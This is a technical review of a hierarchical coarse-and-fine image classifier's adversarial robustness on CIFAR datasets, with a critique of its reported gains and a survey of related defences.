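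TRADES also needs a weight for its robustness penalty. Ma and colleagues tried ten weights on a ResNet10 that classified all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They chose 9, which gave the highest accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack (45.38%) and 75.61% accuracy on clean images. A weight of 5 gave 78.39% on clean images and only one point less under attack. They reused 9 on the other datasets, although a weight tuned on a ten-class task may not suit a network with five classes.

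### Multiplying the outputs

The composite computes the probability of class $y$ from the rule of total probability. Because each class belongs to only one group, every term but one in the sum is zero, which leaves

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x),$$

where $z$ is the group that contains $y$. The coarse network supplies $P(z \mid x)$ and the fine network for that group supplies $P(y \mid x, z)$.

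Suppose the image is a cat from CIFAR-10, and the coarse network gives 0.9 to animals and 0.1 to vehicles. The animal network gives 0.5 to cat, 0.3 to dog and 0.2 to the other four animals together. The vehicle network gives 0.7 to truck and 0.3 to the other three vehicles together. The composite then gives cat 0.45, dog 0.27, the other animals 0.18, truck 0.07 and the other vehicles 0.03. These add up to 1, and the composite predicts cat.

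The HAR network uses soft routing. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) instead describes it as identifying the group first and then using that group's network, which would be hard routing. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) formally defines hard routing for a different classifier.

Separate training is also reasonable because the composite multiplies the networks' probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the composite's loss is the sum of the coarse and fine networks' losses. For the cat, the composite's loss is $-\ln 0.45 \approx 0.80$, of which 0.11 comes from the coarse network and 0.69 from the animal network. Because the networks share no weights, minimising the composite's total loss on clean images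 is the same as minimising each network's loss separately on the images described above.

*A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses the same factorisation for classifiers that learn groups of classes one after another. It proves that the total loss is low if and only if the losses on both subtasks are low.

Under attack the equality becomes an inequality. Write $L_c$ for the coarse network's loss and $L_f$ for the loss of the right fine network. Then

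$$\max_{\delta}\big[L_c(x+\delta)+L_f(x+\delta)\big] \;\le\; \max_{\delta}L_c(x+\delta)+\max_{\delta}L_f(x+\delta).$$

The left side is the worst loss that one perturbation can cause in the whole composite. Separate adversarial training aims to reduce the right side, which is an upper bound on the composite's worst-case loss. The bound is loose when the coarse and fine networks are vulnerable to different perturbations.

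Multiplying the coarse and fine probabilities also gives a guarantee. Suppose that, for every perturbation within the budget, the coarse network gives the group containing the true class a probability of at least 0.8, and that group's fine network gives the true class at least 0.7. The true class then has an overall probability of at least 0.56, so no other class can win, whatever the other fine networks output. Those networks can affect the prediction only when the product can fall to one half or below.

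### Parameters, images and computation

Ma and colleagues used small component networks so that a larger total size would not explain any advantage over the flat network. This control worked only on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Networks in the composite | Parameters, composite | Parameters, flat network | Training images, coarse network | Training images, each fine network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 14.7 million | 21.3 million (ResNet34) | 50,000 | 30,000 (animals), 20,000 (vehicles) |
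| 25-class subset | 6 | 29.4 million | 25.6 million (ResNet50) | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21 | 102.9 million | 25.6 million (ResNet50) | 50,000 | 2,500 |

On the 25-class subset, the flat network is slightly smaller than the composite by Ma and colleagues' count of 4.9 million parameters per ResNet10, although they state that it is larger. On CIFAR-100, the composite has four times as many parameters as the flat network.

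Training the whole composite takes about as much computation as training two ResNet10s on the full dataset, because the 20 fine networks together process each CIFAR-100 training image only once per epoch. At test time, though, all 21 networks must run on each image. Each fine network also gets far fewer weight updates than the coarse network. Its 2,500 images fill 20 batches, which gives about 4,000 updates over 200 epochs, compared with about 78,000 for the coarse network.

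### Why robust training needs more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simple problem in which one training example is enough for an accurate classifier but not for a robust one. Each input has $d$ coordinates. The two classes have opposite means, with coordinates of typical size 1, and random noise of size $\sigma \approx d^{1/4}$ hides them. A learner can average $n$ labelled examples to estimate the mean with an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each coordinate.

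On a clean input these errors mostly cancel, because the classifier sums over all the coordinates. An attacker can stop them from cancelling by shifting every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction. When the errors dominate the estimate, this lowers the classifier's score by about $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$, while the score itself is only about $d$. To be robust, the classifier therefore needs roughly

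$$n \approx \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \epsilon^2\sqrt d$$

examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. For inputs the size of a CIFAR image, $\sqrt d$ is about 55.

A similar gap appeared on real images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified attacked training images almost perfectly, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower. How much extra data robustness requires depends on the dataset. On MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, adding a layer that thresholds the pixel values greatly reduced the need for extra data. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

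Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured the effect of training set size by training on subsets of CIFAR-10 with total computation held constant. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at a Euclidean perturbation budget of 36/255. On CIFAR-100 the gains were much smaller at first, with almost no improvement among the smallest training sets.

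Prach and Lampert's explanation is that ordinary networks can learn from faint signals that robust networks cannot use. When they removed the 512 strongest principal components from CIFAR-10, only about 2% of the variance remained, yet an ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly.

A fine network on CIFAR-100 trains on one-twentieth of the dataset, or 4.3 halvings. At five points per halving, it would lose about 22 points. This estimate is too high, because Prach and Lampert removed images from every class, whereas a fine network keeps all 500 training images for each of its five classes. The images it lacks are from the other 95 classes, and they would help only to the extent that they teach features its own classes share.

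Some evidence suggests that features shared between classes matter for robustness. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, measured how much an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network relied on the same features for different classes. Their measure fell from 25.6, when robust accuracy peaked at 47.8%, to 9.0 after 200 epochs, when robust accuracy was 42.5%. They argue that a feature such as wheels raises the scores of both cars and trucks, so a network can lower its training loss by ignoring wheels, even though wheels help rule out the other eight classes.

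If they are right, dividing the classes has opposite effects on the two levels. The coarse network has a single label for cars and trucks, so wheels no longer raise the score of a wrong class, and training does not push the network to discard them. A fine network for large carnivores can learn about fur only from bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves, while a flat network is also trained on foxes, rabbits and squirrels.

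Designers could give the fine networks more images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes training on so many generated CIFAR-10 images that each one appeared only once, and a generator could supply images for a single group in the same way. The extra images may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into a part that depends on labels and a part that measures only whether predictions stay stable. The TRADES penalty also doesn't use labels, so designers could in principle apply it to the 47,500 training images from other groups when training a fine network.

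A designer can also use the groups without dividing the data. Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, trained a single network first on broad groups and then on progressively narrower ones, copying the output weights of each group to its subgroups. They used a hard dataset with 1,010 classes. At the largest of their three training budgets, accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack rose from 4.31% to 6.07%, and clean accuracy rose from 19.65% to 23.29%.

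Data may not always be the main limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 vision models and finds that ten times the data reduced the success of attacks by 3.2% on average, while ten times the model size reduced it by 13.4%. Those attacks were corruptions, masks and style changes made without access to the model, so the result may not hold for PGD. If it does, the small size of a ResNet10 could limit its robustness more than its small training set does. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min et al., 2020) proves that, for some simple problems, extra data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. A wider gap doesn't imply that a robust network is better off with less data.

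### Images from groups a fine network never saw

A fine network's probabilities add up to 1 for any image, so a vehicle network given a picture of a cat still divides all the probability among its four vehicle classes. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the same behaviour in classifiers that learn their classes in stages. Without a way to detect novelty, these classifiers tend to assign unfamiliar images to the classes they have already learned.

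Training all the networks together would not necessarily help. The composite's cross-entropy loss for a cat depends only on the coarse network and the animal network, so it does not constrain the vehicle network's output. That output can still overturn a correct coarse decision, as in the earlier four-class example.

Adversarial training reduces this confidence but does not remove it. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) found that adversarially trained networks were significantly less overconfident than ordinary ones. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) tested CIFAR-10 networks on images from outside their ten classes. An adversarially trained network had an average confidence of 55.8% in its top class, compared with 62.0% for an ordinary network. Equal confidence in all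 ten classes would be 10% each.

An attacker can raise a network's confidence on outside images. Without an attack, the adversarially trained network of Augustin and colleagues was more confident on a random CIFAR-10 image than on a random outside image 88.9% of the time. When they perturbed the outside images within a Euclidean budget of 1.0, this fell to 57.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) reports that attacks aimed at a chosen class fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on 22.9% of ordinary images, but on 87.9% of inputs that started as random noise. The rate could be lower for a HAR fine network, because a cat is much more like a vehicle photograph than noise is.

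*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) shows theoretically that the most common kinds of network become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. However, pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far a real image can be from that data.

Augustin and colleagues offer a remedy that would suit fine networks. To the usual adversarial training loss they add a second term, with weight $\lambda$, which asks for equal probabilities on outside images:

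$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon_o} L(\text{uniform}, f(x'))\Big].$$

This cut the average confidence on outside images from 55.8% to 31.9%. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 from 70.4% to 73.3% and clean accuracy from 90.8% to 91.1%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 45.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.2%.

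Their outside images came from a separate collection of 80 million, whereas a fine network could use the other groups in its own dataset. If the CIFAR-100 fine networks for the wrong groups gave each of their five classes a probability of exactly 0.2, they could never overturn a correct choice of group. However, training a fine network on all 50,000 images would take 20 times as much computation per epoch as training it on its own group alone.

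Another option is to give each fine network an extra "unknown" class trained on images from the other groups, as *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) does for classifiers that learn in stages. This would partly duplicate the coarse network, since, as Kim and colleagues prove, detecting images from outside a group well leads to choosing the group well, and vice versa.

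### The worst-case targeted attack

Because ordinary PGD often stops at another class in the right group, Ma and colleagues measure hierarchical robustness by trying every class outside the group in turn:

1. List the classes outside the image's true group. There are 95 on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 there are four for an animal and six for a vehicle.
2. Take one of them as the target $\hat y$ and run PGD with the direction of each step reversed, so that it lowers the loss for $\hat y$ instead of raising the loss for the true class. Each step has size $\epsilon/4$.
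3. If the network now predicts $\hat y$, count the image as lost.
4. Otherwise move on to the next target. The image survives if the attack fails for every target.

With 200 steps per target, attacking one CIFAR-100 image can take 19,000 steps, and each step needs gradients from the composite. Ma and colleagues therefore attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images instead of all 10,000.

Choosing a target matters especially for a composite. The loss for the target "truck" depends on both the coarse probability of vehicles and the vehicle network's confidence in trucks, so the attack raises both. When the image is a cat, untargeted PGD on the true class's cross-entropy gets no gradient from the vehicle network, so it isn't guided toward images that make that network overconfident.

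The attack misses some errors because, under the rule in step 3, an image counts as misclassified only if a run produces the class it targeted. If PGD perturbs an image of a cat towards "truck" and the composite network predicts "ship", the prediction is outside the cat's group, but the attempt counts as a failure. Reported hierarchical robustness can therefore be too high for both flat and composite networks. Counting any prediction outside the group as a successful attack would fix this without extra computation.

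Other attacks can do better than the "worst-case" one. On a HAR network with ordinary training, a 20-step attack through the coarse network alone caused every image to be misclassified, while the 200-step attack on the whole composite left 3.3% correctly classified.

Jeanneret and colleagues target all the outside classes in a single run. One of their losses compares the true class with every class beyond a chosen distance in the hierarchy. Another compares the total probabilities of whole groups. In a HAR network, a group's total is its coarse probability, because the fine probabilities within the group add up to 1. The exact version of this loss would therefore attack only the coarse network. But Jeanneret and colleagues replace each total with the group's highest class score for speed. Applied to a HAR network, this shortcut would compare the groups by their coarse probability multiplied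 by the highest probability from their fine network, and the group with the largest product contains the predicted class.

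## Controlled comparison of the coarse-and-fine network with a single network

Ma and colleagues compared the HAR network with flat networks on CIFAR-10, the 25-class subset of CIFAR-100 and the full CIFAR-100, and concluded that it "significantly improves" hierarchical robustness. On CIFAR-10 and the subset, the HAR network withstood 1.5 to 11 percentage points more of the attacks aimed at other groups. On the full CIFAR-100, the margin was four images out of 1,000 with adversarial training and one with TRADES, and the HAR network's clean accuracy was about ten points lower.

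### What the figures measure

Ma and colleagues trained the flat networks and the composites of ResNet10s in three ways: on clean images only, with adversarial training, and with TRADES. Attacks have a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

In the tables below, "class" is the percentage of images the network puts in the right class, and "group" is the percentage it puts in any class of the right group. The untargeted attack is ordinary PGD, and the "targeted" column gives the percentage of images that survive the worst-case attack.

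An image can survive the targeted attack even if the network never classifies it correctly. For example, a cat that the network labels as a dog both before and after the attack counts as a survivor. This is how the TRADES-trained composite can have a targeted accuracy of 58.96% on the 25-class subset, although it classifies only 55.44% of clean images correctly. Ma and colleagues formally define a hierarchical adversarial example as one that starts from a correctly classified image, but they describe targeted accuracy as a share of all the images they attacked. They do not report how many images stayed correctly classified under this attack.

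### CIFAR-10

| Network | Training | Clean, class | Clean, group | Untargeted, class | Untargeted, group | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ResNet34 | ordinary | 92.88 | 98.93 | 0.00 | 79.73 | 0.00 |
| HAR | ordinary | 92.19 | 98.44 | 0.00 | 65.46 | 0.00 |
| Flat ResNet34 | adversarial | 84.31 | 97.49 | 47.65 | 87.40 | 72.00 |
| HAR | adversarial | 79.80 | 95.57 | 43.82 | 86.38 | 79.52 |
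| Flat ResNet34 | TRADES | 79.70 | 95.69 | 48.89 | 88.15 | 79.76 |
| HAR | TRADES | 77.78 | 94.49 | 46.75 | 86.07 | 81.23 |
| Flat ResNet10 | adversarial | 78.38 | 91.57 | 39.68 | 84.11 | 77.44 |
| Flat ResNet10 | adversarial, hierarchical loss | 74.89 | 95.56 | 38.26 | 87.40 | 22.34 |

With adversarial training, the composite's accuracy was 7.52 points higher than the ResNet34's under the targeted attack, but 4.51 points lower on clean images and 3.83 points lower under the untargeted attack. With TRADES, it was 1.47 points higher under the targeted attack, 1.92 points lower on clean images and 2.14 points lower under the untargeted attack. The composite also made serious mistakes more often on clean images. With adversarial training, it confused animals with vehicles on 4.43% of them, compared with 2.51% for the ResNet34.

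If these figures cover all 10,000 test images, the standard error of a difference between two networks is about 0.6 points, so chance in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain either gain. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because Ma and colleagues give no results from repeated runs and a gain of 1.47 points could be within the normal variation between them.

Much of the 7.52-point gain depends on the choice of flat network. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues report that a flat ResNet10 trained on all ten classes reached a targeted accuracy of 77.44%. This is 5.44 points above the ResNet34, which has more than four times as many parameters, and only 2.08 points below the composite. The composite beats this ResNet10 on all five measures, by 1.4 to 4.1 points, but it contains three ResNet10s. A flat network with about 14.7 million parameters, the size of the whole composite,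 would be a fairer comparison than either flat network, but Ma and colleagues did not test one.

Changing the loss achieves about as much hierarchical robustness as dividing the classes. The flat ResNet34 trained with TRADES had a targeted accuracy of 79.76%, slightly above the adversarially trained composite's 79.52%. Their clean accuracies differed by only 0.1 points, and the flat network was five points more accurate under the untargeted attack.

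The TRADES comparison slightly favours the composite. The TRADES penalty weight came from tests on a ResNet10, the architecture of the composite's parts, and Ma and colleagues did not retune it for the flat networks. That is reasonable given their stated aim of demonstrating a new idea rather than reaching the best possible performance, but a separately tuned flat network could well close the 1.47-point gap.

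Training length could matter too. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that accuracy on attacked test images often falls late in adversarial training, so it helps to stop early and keep the best version of the network. Ma and colleagues do not mention early stopping. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021), an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 50.12% under a 20-step PGD attack at its best and 46.50% at the end of training. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 46.58% and 41.90%.

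Such losses are as large as many of the differences between the composite and the flat network. It isn't clear which design they hurt more, because a ResNet34 has more capacity to memorise its training images, but each fine network has fewer images to learn from.

### The 25-class subset

The best results for the composite come from this subset.

| Network | Training | Clean, class | Clean, group | Untargeted, class | Untargeted, group | Targeted |
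|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ResNet50 | ordinary | 72.80 | 92.68 | 0.00 | 65.52 | 0.00 |
| HAR | ordinary | 67.12 | 94.36 | 3.71 | 56.72 | 0.11 |
| Flat ResNet50 | adversarial | 61.96 | 86.08 | 24.12 | 70.68 | 42.20 |
| HAR | adversarial | 57.48 | 89.16 | 25.80 | 63.32 | 52.32 |
| Flat ResNet50 | TRADES | 59.28 | 84.16 | 28.36 | 69.60 | 48.04 |
| HAR | TRADES | 55.44 | 84.96 | 32.80 | 66.36 | 58.96 |

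Targeted accuracy rose by 10.12 points with adversarial training and 10.92 with TRADES. Both gains are far larger than the standard error of each difference, which is about 1.4 points for the subset's 2,500 test images. Here the composite also put more clean images in the right group. Its accuracy on classes under the untargeted attack rose by 1.68 points with adversarial training, which could easily be chance, and by 4.44 points with TRADES, which is more than three standard errors.

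The composite still lost about four points of class accuracy on clean images. Its group accuracy under the untargeted attack was also lower, by 7.36 points with adversarial training and 3.24 points with TRADES. Ma and colleagues have good reason to give more weight to the targeted attack, which is the stronger test because every robustly trained network classifies fewer images correctly under it.

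Network size and the amount of training data again complicate the comparison. The composite is about 15% larger than the ResNet50, but that difference is unlikely to account for a ten-point gain. The choice of flat network may matter more, because a ResNet50 is large for a training set of 12,500 images, and on CIFAR-10 a much smaller flat network did better under the targeted attack. Ma and colleagues did not train a flat ResNet10 on the subset, so we can't tell how much of the gain would remain against that network.

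### CIFAR-100

The gain almost disappears on the full dataset. The table gives accuracies under 200-step attacks, the longest that Ma and colleagues used. The untargeted attack covered all 10,000 test images, and the targeted attack covered 1,000 of them.

| Network | Training | Clean, class | Clean, group | Untargeted, class | Untargeted, group | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ResNet50 | ordinary | 73.21 | 82.57 | 0.01 | 24.94 | 0.0 |
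| HAR | ordinary | 63.49 | 81.24 | 0.15 | 29.27 | 3.3 |
| Flat ResNet50 | adversarial | 58.62 | 69.81 | 20.94 | 37.02 | 24.0 |
| HAR | adversarial | 48.53 | 66.23 | 19.89 | 29.93 | 24.4 |
| Flat ResNet50 | TRADES | 57.12 | 67.67 | 26.52 | 41.27 | 28.8 |
| HAR | TRADES | 46.62 | 62.49 | 21.87 | 32.36 | 28.9 |
| Flat ResNet50 | adversarial, targeted perturbations | 64.74 | 75.02 | 16.79 | 40.84 | 21.0 |

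Ma and colleagues describe the rise from 24.0% to 24.4% as a significant improvement. With 1,000 images, an accuracy of 24% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{1000}} \approx 1.35 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If the two networks were tested on separate samples of images, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, and a 95% confidence interval for the gain is −3.4 to +4.2 points.

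If both networks were tested on the same 1,000 images, the comparison is more precise, because only the images on which they disagree matter. In the best case for the composite, it correctly classified four attacked images that the flat network got wrong, and the two agreed on the other 996. Even then, the result would not be statistically significant. If each disagreement is equally likely to favour either network, all four will favour the same one an eighth of the time. With TRADES, the difference is a single image, which is no evidence that either network is more robust.

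The results from shorter attacks are no clearer. With adversarial training, the composite's lead shrank as the attack grew longer, from 1.2 points at 20 steps to 0.9 at 50, 0.8 at 100 and 0.4 at 200. With TRADES, the composite trailed by 0.8 points at 20 steps, 0.9 at 50 and 0.4 at 100, then led by 0.1 at 200. Ma and colleagues take the TRADES results as a sign that the benefit of composition grows with the strength of the attack, but the adversarial training results show the opposite trend. Some of this variation is clearly noise, because the TRADES composite's targeted accuracy rose from 28.9% to 29.3% when the attack went from 50 steps to 100, though a longer attack should be at least as strong. That 0.4-point rise is as large as the biggest gain at 200 steps.

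The results for Euclidean perturbations are similar. The next table gives accuracies at a budget of 0.5, with 200 steps for the untargeted attack and 50 for the targeted one. Ma and colleagues couldn't get reasonable robustness with TRADES in this norm, possibly because they had tuned its weight for the maximum norm, so they left it out.

| Network | Training | Clean, class | Clean, group | Untargeted, class | Untargeted, group | Targeted |
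|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ResNet50 | adversarial | 64.38 | 74.85 | 36.07 | 53.59 | 42.9 |
| HAR | adversarial | 56.96 | 73.31 | 31.70 | 48.91 | 44.0 |
| Flat ResNet50 | adversarial, targeted perturbations | 68.73 | 78.58 | 31.09 | 52.78 | 38.5 |

The composite's gain of 1.1 points amounts to 11 of the 1,000 images, or about half a standard error if each network were tested on a separate sample. On the same images, the gain would be significant only if the two networks' results differed on fewer than about 32 of them. That seems unlikely, because the two designs' clean accuracies differ by more than seven points.

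### What the composite loses on CIFAR-100

The losses on CIFAR-100 are much larger than the gains and well outside sampling error. Accuracy on clean images fell from 58.62% to 48.53% with adversarial training and from 57.12% to 46.62% with TRADES. Under the untargeted attack, accuracy on groups fell by 7.09 and 8.91 points respectively. With adversarial training, the share of clean images assigned to the wrong group rose from 30.2% to 33.8%. The composite did worse despite having four times as many parameters as the flat network.

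Most of the loss in clean accuracy came from choosing the wrong class within the right group. When the adversarially trained flat network put a clean image in the right group, it also chose the right class 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the composite. With ordinary training, the gap was similar (89% for the flat network and 78% for the composite), and the composite's overall clean accuracy was 9.72 points lower. The extra data that robust training needs therefore can't explain most of the loss. More likely, a ResNet10 trained on 2,500 images is a weak classifier for five similar classes, whether or not it trains on attacked images.

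The subset helps narrow down why the targeted gain vanished. Its five fine networks do the same jobs as five of the 20 in the full composite, on the same training images. But in the full composite, the coarse network has to separate 20 groups, several of them kinds of mammal, and 19 fine networks rather than four can be overconfident about an image from outside their group. The flat network it is compared with also gets four times as much training data. Any of these differences could shrink the composite's advantage, and Ma and colleagues did not vary them one at a time.

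Both designs are weak by outside standards. Even the flat network with TRADES trails RobustBench's ResNet-18 trained without extra images. The TRADES-trained composite trails that ResNet-18 by about 19 points on clean images and 6 under attack, even though the composite's robust accuracy was measured with PGD, a weaker attack than the AutoAttack used by RobustBench.

For the 20-step untargeted attack, Ma and colleagues list the same accuracy at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 for every network except the adversarially trained composite, which has 20.28% at the smaller budget and 22.28% at the larger. Doubling the budget should lower accuracy substantially, and in the targeted tests it cut the flat network's accuracy from 43.3% to 24.6%. The repeated figures are consistent with the results of longer attacks at 8/255, so the 4/255 column is probably a copying error. The composite's 50-step accuracy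 of 19.91% suggests that 20.28% is the correct figure for 8/255.

The other inconsistency is in a figure used to motivate fine networks, that 39% of CIFAR-100 errors under attack stayed within the right group. In the main results, 21.36% of attacked images were put in the right class and 37.80% in the right group, so only 16.44 of the 78.64 percentage points of error, or about 21%, stayed within the group. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 agrees with the published 76%. If the lower figure for CIFAR-100 is right, confusion between similar classes causes a smaller share of the errors there, and better fine networks could correct fewer of them.

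### Attacking the coarse network alone

The results for the undefended composites show that the worst-case attack can overestimate robustness. On CIFAR-100, an attack defeated the flat network with ordinary training on every image within 20 steps, but the worst-case attack on the undefended composite of Ma and colleagues failed on 4.0% of images after 20 steps and 3.3% after 200. The composite's true hierarchical robustness is zero, because a 20-step attack on the coarse network alone defeats it on every image.

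The likely reason is that attacking the whole composite is harder. To turn a cat into a truck, the attack must lower both the coarse network's loss and the vehicle network's loss. Each step changes every pixel value according to the sign of the combined gradient, and the two networks' gradients can have opposite signs at the same pixel. The attack on the coarse network lowers only the coarse loss and leaves the choice of vehicle to the vehicle network. Rounding may also hinder the attack on the composite, since undefended networks often give probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that gradients vanish. Extra steps would not help in that case, which is consistent with how little the attack gained between 50 and 200 steps.

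*Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* also found an undefended coarse network easy to fool. Its classifier first sorts ImageNet photographs into eight groups, such as birds, vehicles and food, with 96% accuracy. PGD attacks on this first stage changed the predicted group for all 1,000 test images, and attacks on the fine networks changed the class within the group for 95.7% of them.

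An error of 3.3 points would reverse every gain on CIFAR-100. The error may well be smaller for defended networks, whose probabilities are less extreme, but it would tend to favour the composite, since an attack on a flat network has only one set of gradients to follow. Ma and colleagues argue, correctly, that the attack that the fewest images survive measures robustness most accurately. By the same logic, an image should count as a failure if any attack moves it to another group, whether the attack is untargeted, aimed at the coarse network or aimed at the whole composite. They report each attack separately, so the combined figure is unknown.

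The earlier comparison of the two attacks showed that attacking the coarse network alone was the weaker method against defended composites. But a sample of 1,000 images can't produce a survival rate like 29.96%, so the coarse attack must have covered more images than the attack on the whole composite. This makes the half-point gap for TRADES meaningless. The 5.56-point gap for adversarial training is about four standard errors if the coarse attack covered the full test set, so the difference in samples probably doesn't explain it.

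Given that larger gap, the adversarially trained composite might keep a targeted accuracy closer to 30% with hard routing, about six points above the flat network. Ma and colleagues did not run this experiment, which would require a stronger attack on the coarse network than 20 steps of PGD.

### Single networks that use the groups

A flat network can also be taught which mistakes matter most, and Ma and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One was to change the perturbations used in adversarial training. For each image, they picked a random class outside the right group and ran ten PGD steps towards it. On CIFAR-100, this network scored 64.74% on clean images, compared with 58.62% for a flat network given normal adversarial training. It also put more images in the right group under the untargeted attack, but it did worse under the 200-step targeted attack, with 21.0% compared with 24.0%.

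Ma and colleagues therefore reject the method, but by their own figures it is not obviously a worse choice than the composite. Its targeted accuracy is 3.4 points lower than the adversarially trained composite's, but its clean accuracy is 16.2 points higher. Its three-point deficit against normal adversarial training is only 1.6 standard errors if the samples were separate, although the network trailed at all four attack lengths. The network is probably weaker because a perturbation towards one random class is usually much less harmful than the worst one available, so its training includes fewer strong attacks.

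Their other method adds a penalty for choosing the wrong group:

$$L_{\text{hier}} = L(F(x), y) + L(G(x), z).$$

Here $F$ is the network's output over classes, and $G$ adds up the probabilities within each group. If four classes get 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first two form one group and the last two another, the groups get 0.6 and 0.4. Ma and colleagues list this loss among their ResNet50 baselines but give results for it only with a ResNet10 on CIFAR-10.

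Under the untargeted attack, the new loss raised accuracy on groups from 84.11% to 87.40%, and an untargeted attack on the new loss itself still left 81.12% of images in the right group. But under the targeted attack, accuracy was only 22.34%, compared with 77.44% for the same network trained with the usual loss. No other robustly trained network in the CIFAR-10 tests lost more than about 15 points between the untargeted and targeted attacks. A drop of nearly 60 points suggests misleading gradients or a fault in training, and Ma and colleagues don't explain it. The result is therefore poor evidence that hierarchical losses don't work in general.

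Other researchers have had more success with single networks. Bai and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks already give similar outputs for classes in the same group, even without group labels. They strengthened this tendency with a penalty that pulls the outputs for related classes closer together. At the best point in training, their ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.20% to 85.43%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.58% to 47.21%. Training took about 1% longer. The gain under AutoAttack is small, and Bai and colleagues did not run the worst-case targeted attack. But their method improved both clean and robust accuracy, whereas the composite did not improve both over the larger flat network on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The coarse-to-fine training of Jeanneret and colleagues also raised both clean and robust accuracy.

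*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) offers a more general approach that predates the HAR network. The designer assigns a cost to each way of mistaking one class for another, recorded in a matrix, and training aims to reduce the total cost of the errors an attacker could cause. Hierarchical robustness is the special case in which errors between groups have a cost of 1 and errors within a group have a cost of 0. Ma and colleagues did not compare their design with this method, and its existence contradicts their statement that all earlier work on adversarial examples treated all errors equally. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses the same kind of matrix to train classifiers with certified protection against costly errors, while trying to maintain overall accuracy.

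### Reviews, replications and later work

The DBLP bibliography lists the paper by Ma and colleagues as a 2021 preprint. The paper appears to have no journal or conference version, public peer review or independent replication, so all the evidence on the HAR network comes from one set of experiments by its designers.

Later papers have taken up the problem of severe errors more than the coarse-and-fine design. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* cites the HAR network but doesn't test it. It reports that adversarial training made the errors of a flat ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 more severe, meaning the wrong answers were less closely related to the right ones, even on heavily perturbed images. The main results of Ma and colleagues are consistent with this for clean images, where 35% of the flat network's errors stayed within the right group after ordinary training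 and 27% after adversarial training.

The adversarially trained composite made more errors of both kinds than the flat network. Errors within the right group rose from 11.2% to 17.7% of all clean images, and errors outside it rose from 30.2% to 33.8%. Because the less serious errors grew faster, their share of all errors also rose, to 34%. A measure of average severity would therefore improve even though the composite is less accurate.

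*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* also combines losses from several levels of the class hierarchy, in a single model that matches images with text labels. During training, one perturbation attacks the model's predictions at every level, with more weight on the narrower classes. The model outperformed earlier robust models of its kind across 15 datasets. Its design differs too much from a ResNet10 for a direct comparison, but its results suggest that the collapse of the hierarchical loss on CIFAR-10 had more to do with that experiment than with the idea of combining losses.

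## Other experiments that divide the classes among networks

Researchers tried dividing the classes among networks as a defence several years before the HAR network. The early designs relied on the networks disagreeing about an attacked image rather than on making each network robust, and attacks written for those designs defeated them. Later designs arrange the classes in a hierarchy, as Ma and colleagues do. The gains reported for these later designs depend heavily on what the attacker is allowed to change and on which flat network they are compared with.

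### Specialists that vote

*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) credits the first attempt to make image classifiers robust by combining models to Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*. For each class, they looked at which wrong classes its images were assigned to after an FGSM attack. One specialist network learns the classes that account for at least 80% of these errors, and a second learns all the remaining classes, including the original one. Ten classes give 20 specialists, and a generalist that learns all ten brings the total to 21 networks. Each class belongs to one specialist in every pair and to the generalist, so 11 networks can output it.

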